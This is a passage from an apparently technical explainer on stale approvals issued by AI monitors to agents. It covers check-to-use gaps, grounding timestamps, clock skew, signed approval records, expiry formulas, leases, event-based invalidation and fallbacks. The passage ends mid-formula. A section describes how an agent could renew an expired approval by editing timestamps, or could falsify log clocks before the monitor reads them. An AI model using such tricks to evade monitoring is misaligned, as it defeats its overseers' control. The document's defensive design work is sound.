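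In the other 12 cases nothing changed, but the approval did not cover what the product did. In one, a user approved a command in one folder and the product allowed it in a different folder. In a second, the approval screen left out some of the command's arguments. In a third, a user approved an exact version of a plugin, but Claude Code could load a different version from a branch with the same name. A fresher verdict would have failed in the same way. The vendors made a similar distinction. They classified four of the five cases that involved a change as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of these 12.

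The notices show that both kinds of failure occur in widely used agents, so builders need to check both what an approval covers and whether it still holds. The count does not mean that 29% of all failed approvals are stale, because the notices cover only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed. Most come from one product, perhaps because its maintainers publish more or because more people examine it. The notices also don't show how many approvals worked properly.

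Santos-Grueiro examined two popular tools for building agents, LangChain's component for human approval and the OpenHands development kit, and found that neither rereads the approval policy or the outside facts when an approved action runs. OpenAI's equivalent ties each decision to a particular call and its arguments. This limits what the decision covers, but it would not detect that an insurance estimate had since risen. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which checks the permission and the facts behind it when the action takes effect.

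### How often agents leave a gap

A verdict can expire only if the agent relies on something it checked earlier, and agents often do. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. A manual review found a possible gap in 56 of them (85%), where one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed.

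For tasks in the messaging app Slack, the paired calls were 1.7 seconds apart on average, which is shorter than most of the monitoring delays described earlier. A monitor that reviewed the second call would lengthen the gap. Gaps are also hard to find automatically. A detector that relied on GPT-4o to pick out the risky pairs from tool descriptions caught only 25% of the vulnerable tasks, partly because it did not have access to the user's request.

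The 85% is the share of tasks in which something could change during the gap. Lilienthal and Hong did not measure how often a calendar or an account actually did, and one person's calendar probably almost never changes within 1.7 seconds. They also report that 12% of the trajectories their agent executed contained a vulnerability, or 8% with their defences in place, but they do not explain why this is so much lower than the share of tasks.

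Browser agents have a longer gap because they plan their next step after looking at the page. Jiang and colleagues put this planning time at about 5 to 15 seconds. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement can load during that time and cover the spot where the agent is about to click. In another of their tests, the user allows a purchase of up to $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks.

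Ten open-source agents were tested on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. All ten failed when a value such as a price changed or when something such as a login code expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three mostly avoided this because they selected buttons by identity instead of screen position, but that does not help when the price next to the button has changed.

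The researchers timed the changes on the pages they built to fall inside the gap, so these results show what happens when a page changes, not how often pages change. Bhadane and colleagues found 15 expired approvals in 42 cases, but their test has the same limit because they wrote the sequence of events themselves.

For one browser agent, checking for page changes just before each action cut the gap to about 0.13 seconds and prevented the failure in all 14 test cases. Telling the agent to watch for changes made no measurable difference. A monitor that judges a browser agent's plan from the same picture of the page starts with evidence that is already 5 to 15 seconds old, and the time it takes to reach a verdict adds to that delay.

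### A rate from software development

Uber has measured a similar problem in production, in code changes written by human programmers. A change at Uber must pass tests before it joins the main version, but other changes may join in the meantime and make the test result out of date. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports that, over a year of data, a change based on a version one to ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main version, and that the risk rose with the version's age.

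That figure may include some changes that were faulty from the start, just as the AI judges' figures include mistakes. A second measurement avoids this by counting only changes that work alone but fail when combined with others. The chance of such a conflict was 5% when two pending changes touched the same part of the code, and 40% when 16 did. Before one app launch, hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests were merged within minutes. Together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent hours finding the cause.

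Testing code is more thorough than most monitoring of agents, and results from programmers at one company don't apply to every agent. But coding agents now make the same kind of change to the same kind of shared code, and do so faster. If several agents finish 16 overlapping changes in ten minutes, an approval only minutes old could already carry the higher risk.

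## What must an advisory record so that its age can be known?

An advisory must record its grounding time, which is when the system captured the monitor's evidence. It must also identify the action it evaluates and the state on which it depends, so the runtime can detect when a recent approval has already expired.

Shraga and colleagues propose a minimal record, which they call a freshness contract. Each approval records the situation and action that the judge checked, the grounding time, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback that suits the system. Their simulators count time in shared steps, so they did not have to deal with clocks that disagree or messages that arrive twice. A runtime spread over several machines has to deal with both, so it needs a few more fields.

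### Five seconds or four minutes

Suppose an agent wants to delete an old column, `legacy_email`, from a company's customer database using a migration (a scripted change to the database's structure). The monitor reads the query log, which lists the programs that have used the column. The log reaches the monitor in batches, and the latest batch ends at 14:00:00. The monitor finds no use of the column in 90 days and approves the migration at 14:03:55. The runtime is ready to run it at 14:04:00.

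The approval was stamped five seconds ago, but its evidence is four minutes old. An agent that acts every two seconds could have taken 120 actions in that time, and other people's programs were running too. If a monthly reporting job started reading the column at 14:02, the monitor could not have detected it, and the migration will break the job.

The starting point also determines when the approval expires. With a five-minute limit, it expires at 14:05:00 if the runtime counts from the evidence, but if the runtime counts from the verdict, it lasts until 14:08:55, when the log is nearly nine minutes old. The problem is worse if log collection fails and the monitor rereads the same log every minute, because each new approval would look less than a minute old for as long as the fault lasted.

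If a log's last entry is at 14:00:00, that could mean that nobody used the database afterwards or that collection stopped. The grounding time should therefore be the latest time up to which the collector has confirmed that the log is complete. If a verdict rests on several pieces of evidence, its age is that of the oldest piece.

### The age label on cockpit radar

Pilots have faced the same mistake in cockpit weather displays. In June 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a safety alert about weather images from NEXRAD, the country's network of ground radars. Service providers combine readings from several radar sites into one image and send it to the cockpit. The display counted the image's age from when the provider created it, so the weather data was always older than the age shown. In extreme cases, the oldest data was 15 to 20 minutes older than the display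 indicated, though the NTSB did not think such gaps were typical.

The gaps were smaller in the two fatal accidents that the full alert describes. Near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010, a helicopter's display received an image labelled about one minute old when the weather data was about five minutes old. The image showed severe weather about seven miles from the base where the pilot was trying to land, but the storm was just crossing the base. Near Bryan, Texas, in December 2011, the last three images should each have shown an age of one minute on arrival, but their data was about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aeroplane flew into a developing shower and broke up. AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* reports that the pilot and four passengers died. The alert does not establish that the labels caused either crash.

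Counting an advisory's age from its issue time leaves out the time taken by log collection, queueing and the monitor's own work. Weather radar images can have the same problem. A radar sweep typically takes five to six minutes, according to NCAR, a US atmospheric research centre, and most systems wait for a complete sweep before processing it. If the image's age label starts when the provider creates the image, it doesn't include that time.

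Pilots now have ample guidance about the delay, but this has not solved the problem. Aviation Week found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analyses mention NEXRAD, and several involved misinterpretation. A runtime can do better than a pilot with a misleading label, because it can calculate an advisory's correct age if the record includes the right starting time.

Checks on websites' security certificates already return answers whose age can be known. The issuer of a certificate can revoke it, so other computers ask whether it is still good. *RFC 9919*, a proposed internet standard by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, requires each answer to give the time at which the status was known to be correct, the time the answer was signed, and the time by which newer information will be available. The computer that asked must reject the answer if that last time has passed or is missing.

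An advisory may be signed long after its information was last known to be correct. In *OCSP validation*, Mathieu_Fortin (2016) posted an example on Adobe's user forum in which the server signed an answer at 10:35:38 about a status last known to be correct at 07:29:58. The information was more than three hours old, but would have looked new if its age were counted from the signature.

### A complete record for the migration

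| Field | Value for the migration | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Approved for one use | A retry runs the migration again |
| Grounding time | 14:00:00, the end of the complete log | A new verdict hides old evidence |
| Issue time | 14:03:55 | Operators cannot tell slow review from slow delivery |
| Action | Script 42, with its arguments and a hash of its contents | Someone edits the script after the approval |
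| Target | Table `customers` in database 7c1e | The database's name now leads to a different database |
| State examined | Table structure 41, settings revision 310 | Another migration changes the table first |
| Monitor | Model 3.1, instructions 12, policy 7 | Operators fix a faulty monitor but cannot find the approvals it issued |
| Sequence number | Evidence snapshot 18 | An old approval replaces a newer refusal |
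| Expiry rule | 14:05:00, or any change to the script, table structure, settings or policy | The approval stays in force indefinitely |
| Fallback | Leave the table alone and request a new verdict | The runtime follows its default, which may be to go ahead |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit produces a different code. The five-minute limit is only an example, since the right limit depends on how quickly the facts change. The fallback also depends on the system, and Shraga and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe.

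Some companies would not let an agent run this migration at all. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding agents behind MewDesign, a commercial design product whose developers keep database migrations under human control. The same record would work if the monitor were a person, whose approval may wait longer before anyone uses it.

The action field has to be exact because what runs can differ from what the monitor approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes and could measure this for eight. In four of those eight, a hook, a stored history or the code that resumes a paused run could change what ran after approval. A tool can also keep its name while its behaviour changes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore recommend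 tying each tool's definition to a version and a hash and rechecking the policy when either changes.

Recording the version of the state makes it possible to detect changes that the approval's age cannot reveal. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested a runtime in which several coding sessions share files. One session read a file and queued a change for approval. A second session then saved a newer version. When the runtime released the first session's approved change, it checked the user, the file path, the operation and the permission, but not the file's version, and it overwrote the newer version.

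Zhang and colleagues then built 300 test cases. In 160 of them, the file had changed since the approval. A runtime that ignored versions overwrote newer data in all 160, while one that compared versions blocked all 160 and still ran the 140 valid changes. These tests show that the version check works, but they don't measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. The researchers add that a fixed time limit cannot replace the version check, because a short limit rejects approvals that followed a careful review and a long one misses rapid edits.

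The version field must cover every fact the verdict relied on, which may include more than the target. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves an invoice for payment, and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, but the approval should no longer count. A database can number the versions of its table structures, but some facts have no version number, such as a colleague's intention to start a reporting job soon. For these, the runtime has to fall back on the age of the evidence.

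Pang and colleagues report one production case in which a reviewer's findings led to a new version of a proposed code change after the earlier version had passed its tests. The workflow voided the old approval and test results. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the required checks still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of reusing them. It did not have to judge whether the two versions were similar enough to reuse the checks. This single case doesn't show how reliably the workflow does this.

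Test results and verdicts also depend on what produced them, so Jarmak ties each verdict to the verifier's version and the environment it ran in. For an AI monitor, the version should include its instructions and policy, since a change to either can change its answer even when the model stays the same.

### Clocks that disagree

The runtime calculates an advisory's age by subtracting one time from another, and the two times may come from different machines. *The Trouble with Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Martin Kleppmann's textbook, warns that a machine's clock may be far out of sync with other machines' clocks or jump suddenly, and that engineers rarely have a good measure of its error.

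Suppose the log server's clock is 90 seconds fast and stamps the evidence 14:01:30 instead of 14:00:00. At 14:04:00 the runtime calculates an age of two and a half minutes instead of four, and it would accept the approval until 14:06:30. A slow runtime clock has a similar effect. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that a server whose clock is far behind may accept expired login tickets.

If the operators know the largest likely disagreement, *E*, the runtime can add it:

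age = (time of use − grounding time) + *E*

*RFC 9919*, by contrast, allows some tolerance after an answer expires, perhaps as much as a day where clocks are poorly synchronised. In the standard's example, an answer is valid for two days, so a few extra seconds hardly matter. A five-minute approval to delete data should instead expire early to allow for uncertainty about the clocks.

Measuring age with a single clock is better where possible. The runtime can read its clock just before it requests the table's current structure, and again when it uses the approval. The database answers after the request, so the calculated age can be too high but not too low, as long as the clock does not jump. This method does not work for logs that arrive in batches, because their contents were already old when the runtime asked for them. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a system for approving agents' actions,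 does not calculate delays by subtracting one service's clock from another's. It also warns against treating the time of an approval check as the time of the action that followed.

Future timestamps also need a rule, because a grounding time of 14:10 checked at 14:04 would give a negative age and pass any age limit. The system in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) accepts an agent's request only if its timestamp is at most 30 seconds behind the system's clock by default, and at most one second ahead of it.

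The runtime can use a random number instead of a clock to prove that the monitor answered after a request. It sends a new random number, called a nonce, with the request, and the monitor returns it with the verdict. The nonce does not prove that the evidence is new, because the monitor may have read a four-minute-old log before answering.

### Advisories out of order or delivered twice

Suppose the monitor approves the migration using snapshot 18 of the evidence. A minute later, snapshot 19 shows the reporting job, and the monitor refuses. A network delay holds up the approval, so the refusal arrives first. If the runtime follows the advisory that arrived last, it deletes the column.

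Sequence numbers prevent an old approval from overriding a newer advisory if the runtime ignores any approval with a lower number than the latest advisory for that target. The number should identify the snapshot the monitor examined, rather than the order in which verdicts arrive. A slow monitor may finish with snapshot 18 after a fast one has finished with snapshot 19, and numbering by completion would give the older evidence the higher number. The runtime should be more cautious about ignoring old refusals, because a slow, thorough monitor may have noticed something that the fast one missed.

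If a program pauses after a correct check, the result can be out of date by the time it acts. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that freezes while it has temporary permission to change a file, then writes to the file without noticing that the permission has expired. Hazelcast, a distributed data platform, gives each new permission holder a higher number. The program sends its number with each write, and the storage service rejects the write if the number is lower than one it has already seen. For the migration, the database would have to check the number itself. That would stop an approval that a newer one has replaced, but the number doesn't change when an approval expires, so the database would also have to check the expiry time.

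A late message can also reach the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues studied software that runs AI models and reuses blocks of memory. If a failure report identifies a block only by its number and arrives after the block has passed to another user, the software can disrupt the new user's work. Their fix adds a generation number that changes whenever the block is reassigned.

Networks often resend messages when a reply goes missing, so a runtime may receive the same approval twice. Each approval therefore needs a unique identifier and a mark that shows whether the runtime has used it. Pang and colleagues include such a mark in their approval receipts. The runtime in *Beyond Approved Actions* claims the approval in one indivisible step before it acts, so a retry or a second worker cannot use it again. *Names Are Not Objects* handles repeated requests similarly and saves each identifier to disk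 before accepting the request, so that the identifiers survive a restart.

### Why the agent must not write the times

If the agent could edit the record, it could renew an expired approval by changing 14:00 to 14:04. It could also make the approval look new without intending any harm, if it copied the advisory into its notes and left out the grounding time or replaced it with the current time.

The monitor should sign the whole record with a key that the agent cannot reach, and the runtime should check the signature so that later changes can be detected. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten runtimes they audited produced an approval record that an outside party could verify. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that uses a machine separate from the agent's to check signed messages from users. It rejects repeated messages and, by default, any whose timestamp is off by more than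 300 seconds.

An advisory with a valid signature can still contain false times. If the agent has administrator rights on the machine that writes the query log, it can change that machine's clock or the log's timestamps before the monitor reads them, and the monitor would then sign a false grounding time. The log collector and its clock therefore also have to be outside the agent's control.

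## How long should an advisory stay valid?

An advisory should stay valid until the chance that its facts have changed reaches the highest level the operator will accept, or until the runtime receives a report of a relevant change, whichever comes first. A time limit needs only a clock, but it doesn't protect against changes that happen before it runs out. Expiring the advisory when a change is reported is faster and more precise, but it works only if the report reaches the runtime, so most systems need both.

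The limits below apply to approvals. Relying on an old refusal may delay useful work, but it is usually safer than relying on an old approval.

### Time limits and leases

A time-to-live is how long an advisory may be used without a new check. Internet name servers, which turn site names into network addresses, send a time-to-live with each answer, and other computers reuse the answer for that long. The address may change in the meantime, so the time-to-live is only an estimate of how long the answer will stay correct.

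*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a stronger arrangement called a lease, which combines a time limit with a guarantee that the fact will not change during that time without the holder's agreement. In their example, a workstation loads a program from a file server and receives a ten-second lease on the file. If it needs the program again five seconds later, it uses its own copy without asking the server. If someone tries to install a new version during those ten seconds, the server first asks every leaseholder to agree. If a leaseholder does not answer, the server waits until the lease runs out.

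For the `legacy_email` migration in the previous section, the database could grant a five-minute lease that keeps the table's structure unchanged while the runtime prepares to run the approved script. But a lease works only when whoever grants it controls the fact it guarantees. The database can block other migrations, but it cannot stop a colleague from planning a report that needs the column. A lease also makes other people wait, so it would be a poor way to protect an approval through an overnight review.

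In the file system Gray and Cheriton measured, ten-second leases cut the messages needed to keep copies current to about a tenth of the number needed to check on every read. Longer leases saved little more. The saving came from reusing the same lease. An approval for a single deletion is used only once, so it needs to last only long enough to reach the runtime and take effect.

A limit can also be too short. Gray and Cheriton subtract delivery time and clock uncertainty from the length of the lease, and they point out that if nothing is left, no lease would be better, because others wait and the holder gains nothing. The monitor in the opening example takes 30 seconds to deliver an advisory, so with any limit under 30 seconds, every approval would expire before it arrived.

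### A limit from the rate of change

Suppose that changes that would make an approval wrong occur at random, at a constant average rate λ. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give the chance that a fact still holds after a time τ as e^(−λτ). The chance that it has changed is therefore 1 − e^(−λτ). If the operator accepts a risk of at most ε, the longest safe period is

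TTL = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

With one such change an hour and a tolerated risk of 1%, this gives 0.01005 hours, or about 36 seconds.

| Average rate of invalidating changes | Limit at 1% risk | Limit at 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 0.6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| One an hour | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| One a day | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| One every 30 days | 7.2 hours | 43 minutes |

The 1% risk applies to an approval used at the last permitted moment. If the runtime uses approvals at times spread evenly over the 36 seconds, the average risk is about 0.5%.

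An advisory's age counts from its grounding time, so the 30 seconds it takes to arrive leave the agent only six seconds of the 36-second limit, enough for three actions. The database approval in the first section was 40 seconds old at use and would have expired. At two invalidating changes an hour, the limit would be 18 seconds and no approval would arrive in time. The operator would then need a faster monitor, a higher tolerance for risk or a different kind of rule.

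The rate λ should count only changes that would alter the verdict. Someone may edit a settings file every hour, but if only one edit in 50 affects which database the file names, λ is one change in 50 hours and the limit at 1% is half an hour. An approval that depends on several independent facts stays valid for less time because the facts' rates of change add up. With five facts that each change once an hour, the limit falls from 36 seconds for one such fact to seven seconds.

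Even if the records show no invalidating change in 90 days, the true rate could still be above zero. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on that rate at about three events in the period observed, or one every 30 days here. At that rate, the table gives a validity limit of about seven hours at 1% risk.

### When the rate is not constant

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at every moment, which is rarely true of changes people make. Suppose a settings file changes 24 times a day, always during the eight working hours. It changes once an hour on average, but three times an hour during working hours. An approval that is 36 seconds old then has a 3% risk of being out of date during working hours and no risk at night.

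Approvals are more likely to go out of date when changes come in bursts. If all 24 changes come at random moments within one five-minute software release, an approval checked during the release and used 36 seconds later, while the release is still under way, has a 94% chance of being out of date. The merges before Uber's app launch were such a burst. An operator can estimate separate rates of change for busy and quiet periods, or void all outstanding approvals when a release begins.

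How long an advisory should stay valid also depends on the agent's speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) studies permissions that an agent can keep using after an administrator withdraws them, until they expire. The maximum number of unauthorised operations is the agent's speed multiplied by the time limit. In one simulation, an agent running at 100 operations per time step carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations under a 60-step limit. When it instead had to renew its permission after every 50 operations, it carried out 50.

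That simulation had no randomness, so its results only confirm the multiplication. In a slower scenario with ten agents, a time limit allowed about 30 unauthorised operations and a limit of 60 operations per permission allowed about 32. Counting operations therefore helps most with very fast agents. Most agents described earlier take a few seconds per action, but a single action may start a script that makes thousands of calls.

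An approval limited only by an operation count does not expire while the agent is idle. An agent that stops for the night with 49 operations left can resume in the morning on the previous day's approval, however much other people have changed in the meantime. The count also does not limit the effect of each operation, as Parakhin acknowledges, and one of the 50 may delete a database. A sensible rule would end the approval after 50 operations or at the time limit, whichever comes first.

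### The Freshness-Bounded Shield

A single time limit keeps every approval valid for the same length of time, whether the system is far from danger or very close to it. The Freshness-Bounded Shield, which Shraga and colleagues designed for their simulated systems, instead calculates how long each approval stays valid. It divides the distance to the safety limit by the amount of recent movement.

In the sensor network, for example, the share of lost data packets must not exceed 0.10. Suppose the monitor's reading is 0.06 and has recently moved by about 0.005 per step:

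(0.10 − 0.06) / 0.005 = 8 steps

If the movement doubles to 0.010 per step, the approval lasts only four steps. The shield would accept a six-step-old approval in the slower-changing network but reject it in the faster-changing one. If the reading is already at or beyond the limit, the shield rejects every approval.

The shield measures movement with a running average that gives the latest change a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%. If packet loss jumps from 0.06 to 0.09, the average movement rises only from 0.005 to 0.0075, but the distance to the limit shrinks to 0.01, so a new approval lasts just one step. An approval issued immediately before the jump still lasts eight steps, because the shield calculated its duration from the earlier readings.

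A reading that hardly moves would give an advisory far too long a life. With movement of 0.00001 per step, the same margin would give 4,000 steps. The shield therefore sets a minimum value for movement and caps the advisory's life.

Shraga and colleagues tested the shield on correct approvals that were eight steps old when used. The shield cut the expiry rate to zero in three of the five systems, to 0.6% in the job queue, and to 1.8% in the online marketplace.

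A low expiry rate proves little on its own, because a rule that rejects every approval would have an expiry rate of zero. The study therefore also measured the sensor network's performance with a reward score, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Rule in the sensor network | Approvals that had expired | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | 24.0% | −960 |
| Recent movement only | 23.9% | −965 |
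| Distance to the limit only | 0% | −1,050 |
| Fixed deadline | Not reported | −1,200 |
| Freshness-Bounded Shield | 0% | −960 |

The shield removed the expired approvals without lowering the reward. The fixed deadline did much worse, but the test put it at a disadvantage because every approval was eight steps old, so a single deadline had to accept or reject them all. Its score of −1,200 probably came from rejecting nearly everything and using the fallback. A fixed deadline might do better where approvals vary in age, but it could not separate safe approvals from risky ones of the same age, as the shield could.

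The shield is a heuristic because it relies on typical movement. If a reading could never move by more than *b* in one step, it would be guaranteed not to cross the limit within K steps as long as K × *b* was no larger than the margin. But the shield uses the recent average movement instead of the maximum. If packet loss usually moves by 0.005 per step but can jump by 0.02, the shield would allow eight steps when only two are guaranteed.

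The test conditions also favoured the shield. The shield monitored the same number used to judge whether an action was acceptable, and a fixed rule issued the approvals rather than an AI judge. The researchers measured reward in only one system.

Many approvals for coding agents involve no quantity that suits this calculation. For example, nobody can measure how close a user is to changing their mind about a deletion. But a runtime could use the calculation for budgets, disk space or error rates. If a team has $1,000 left and spends about $50 a minute, the approval of a $200 purchase has a margin of $800 and might last 16 minutes, or less if spending tends to jump.

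### Expiry when something changes

Under an event-based rule, an approval ends when something it depends on changes, however long that takes. The file-version check from the previous section, which Zhang and colleagues tested, is a simple example. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses two counters to extend the idea to an agent's permissions.

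The authority epoch is a number that goes up whenever the agent's overall permissions change. Suppose an agent gets approval for a trade under epoch 41 and the order joins a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which starts epoch 42. The runtime compares the two numbers before it submits the order and, because they differ, requires a complete new authorisation. A check like this could have stopped OpenClaw's queued actions from running under rules that the operator had since tightened.

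The basis version covers facts that affect particular actions but not the agent's overall permissions. For example, an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000 and has compliance clearance for an $8,000 order. If the compliance team withdraws the clearance while the order is waiting, the epoch stays the same because the agent's limit is still $10,000, but the basis version goes up and the approval becomes invalid. Shajari's prototype includes the epoch but not the basis version.

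With an epoch, if the agent's limit falls from $10,000 to $5,000, every queued order needs a new approval, even one for $200. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, try to avoid this waste by checking whether a change matters to the decision. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. They consider four changes, each of which produces a new version number somewhere. The refund is still acceptable if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker pays the refund first.

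Their system stores the conditions behind the refund, such as "the amount does not exceed the limit", and rechecks only those that a change could affect. The researchers ran 15 cases 210,000 times in total. A rule that started over after any version change stopped every invalid action, but it also discarded all 84,000 actions that were still valid. The selective system stopped every invalid action and kept every valid one. Developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the test shows that the method works with a complete list of conditions, but not that an AI monitor can write such a list.

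A runtime can also reduce false expiry by tracking smaller pieces of evidence. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a store of verified facts for coding agents. The store hashes only the passage that supports each fact, so an edit elsewhere in the file leaves the fact valid. If the passage itself changes, the system withholds any answer that depends on the fact until it has rebuilt the fact.

Approvals that depend on something being absent need a different kind of record. For the `legacy_email` migration, an edit to an existing log entry matters less than a new program that uses the column. *REVISE* (2026), a system that works out which parts of an agent's work a revision affects, handles this by recording when a step has looked through a whole collection. Adding or removing any item then counts as a change to the evidence.

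Event-based rules can also reduce the monitor's work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a review system for OpenAI's Codex that reuses a completed review as long as the evidence behind it hasn't changed. If the user asks a follow-up question, the agent doesn't have to check the same code again.

### Changes that nobody reports

Unchanged evidence is reassuring only if it would change when the facts do. In one of the five tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test their review system, the agent had to verify a connection to an outside service. The checks passed because the software returned a stored response without contacting the service, so the response would have been the same even if the service had shut down. The review system caught the problem by examining where the response came from.

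A runtime can also miss a change if the approval isn't linked to the fact that changed. Lyu and colleagues deliberately left out the link between a critical fact and an action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases. The system then allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link let an unsafe action through.

Checking the wrong record has the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed the refund policy after the check but before the payment. The system compared only the order version, which had not changed, and the refund went through in all 100 runs. When it also compared the policy version, it blocked the refund in all 100.

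Sometimes a report arrives but nothing connects it to the approval. Merimi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency work at a substation, which will cut power to the restaurant's district. The announcement mentions neither the restaurant nor the district, so a search for either name would not find it.

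The researchers tested ways to match news to earlier decisions, using 128 invented decisions. Matching the news against the text of each decision found 62% of the items that should have changed a decision. Adding all the background facts about each decision raised this to 100% but also delivered 89 misleading items. As a compromise, an AI model wrote three to eight "watch conditions" at the time of each decision, describing events that would upset it. Matching against these conditions found 92% of the important items and delivered 20 misleading ones.

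A monitor could do the same by attaching to each approval a list of events that would void it. This seems worth trying, since the monitor has just examined the evidence and is well placed to identify what its verdict depends on. Some lists would still be incomplete, and the runtime would need another rule for those cases.

### Using a clock and events together

The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton describe, combined the two methods in the 1980s. Its server notified each computer when a file changed. Because a notice could get lost, the computers also contacted the server every ten minutes, which limited how long a lost notice could leave a computer with outdated information.

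This combination allows longer time limits. If the runtime learns at once of a share *q* of the invalidating changes, the clock has to cover only the rest:

TTL = −ln(1 − ε) / ((1 − *q*)λ)

With one change an hour and a tolerated risk of 1%, reporting 90% of changes raises the limit from 36 seconds to six minutes. If each report takes five seconds to arrive, the runtime has not yet received reports of changes from the last five seconds, so the limit falls to a little over five minutes.

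The share of changes that go unreported is hard to measure, but an operator can estimate it by rechecking a random sample of unexpired approvals and counting those that have become wrong without notice. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of when agents can safely reuse earlier work, includes random audits in its model and distinguishes changes that the system announces from those it does not.

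Different facts behind the same approval can have different rules. For the migration, they might look like this:

| What the approval depends on | What ends the approval |
|---|---|
| The contents of script 42 | Any edit, because the hash no longer matches |
| The structure of the `customers` table | A new version number, which the database checks as it runs the migration |
| The company's rules on migrations | A new policy version |
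| No program uses `legacy_email` | A report of a program that does, or the five-minute limit |

The approval ends as soon as any of these conditions occurs. The hash and version checks need no time limit if the runtime makes them at the moment of use. The last fact needs one, because a program can start reading the column without any notification.

A five-minute limit fits a tolerated risk of 1% if unreported programs start using the column about once every eight hours. The real rate is probably much lower for a column that nobody has used in 90 days, so the limit could be longer. But even a five-minute limit would miss the reporting job that starts at 14:02, unless someone reports it. A shorter limit would make such a miss less likely but would lead to more rejected approvals. To catch the job reliably, the system would need to receive a notice whenever a program starts using the column,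 or check again what is using it just before the migration runs.

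## What should happen when an approval has expired or never arrives?

A runtime without a valid approval should normally hold the action, try for a limited time to get a new verdict, and refuse the action if none arrives. It should go ahead without approval only if someone can easily undo the action, or if stopping would do more harm than a mistake. Operators need to choose the response in advance, because otherwise the runtime follows whatever default its developers gave it.

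Suppose the approval for the `legacy_email` migration expired at 14:05, and the runtime is ready to run the script at 14:06. It has six choices:

| Response | What it means for the migration | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The script runs on the expired approval | Someone can undo the effect cheaply, or stopping would do more harm |
| Ask again | The monitor reads a newer query log | The monitor works and can get newer evidence |
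| Wait | The runtime holds the script until the next log arrives | The delay is short and nothing gets worse meanwhile |
| Use a fallback | The agent runs the script on a test copy instead | A safer action exists and has its own approval |
| Ask a person | The database administrator decides | Someone who knows the system can answer in time |
| Refuse | The column stays | Nobody can undo the effect, and the other responses have failed |

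A runtime can try several of these in turn. It might query the monitor again, wait two minutes for an answer, then contact the administrator, and refuse the action if nobody has replied within an hour. Querying the monitor again helps only if the monitor gets newer evidence than the log that ended at 14:00.

The runtime also has to distinguish a refusal from a missing answer. Santos-Grueiro's system for checking approvals reports one error when required evidence is missing and another when the evidence is complete but outdated or belongs to another action. Missing evidence may mean a service is down, while outdated evidence usually means the agent needs a new approval. If the runtime reported both as "denied", operators might look for a policy problem when the monitor was actually broken.

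### When doing nothing is unsafe

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

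Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the power cut triggered requests from many cars at once. It also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stopped taxis blocked others, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. Agents that share one monitor could get stuck in the same way, for example if each holds a lock on a file that another needs.

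Waymo eventually had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is a fallback that requires some driving but, unlike stopping in a traffic lane, leaves the road clear. Waymo is also giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

A software agent can also be stopped partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's website to a new server, and its approval to start the new server expires after it has shut down the old one. If the runtime holds the next command, the shop stays offline. The agent should have obtained approval for both steps before it began, along with permission to restart the old server if it could not start the new one.

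### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets actions through when it has no verdict, and it fails closed if it blocks them. Neither is always right. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

For an ordinary fault, a rough comparison of costs can settle the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *H* the harm it would then do, and *C* the cost of holding it. Proceeding makes sense if

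*p* × *H* < *C*

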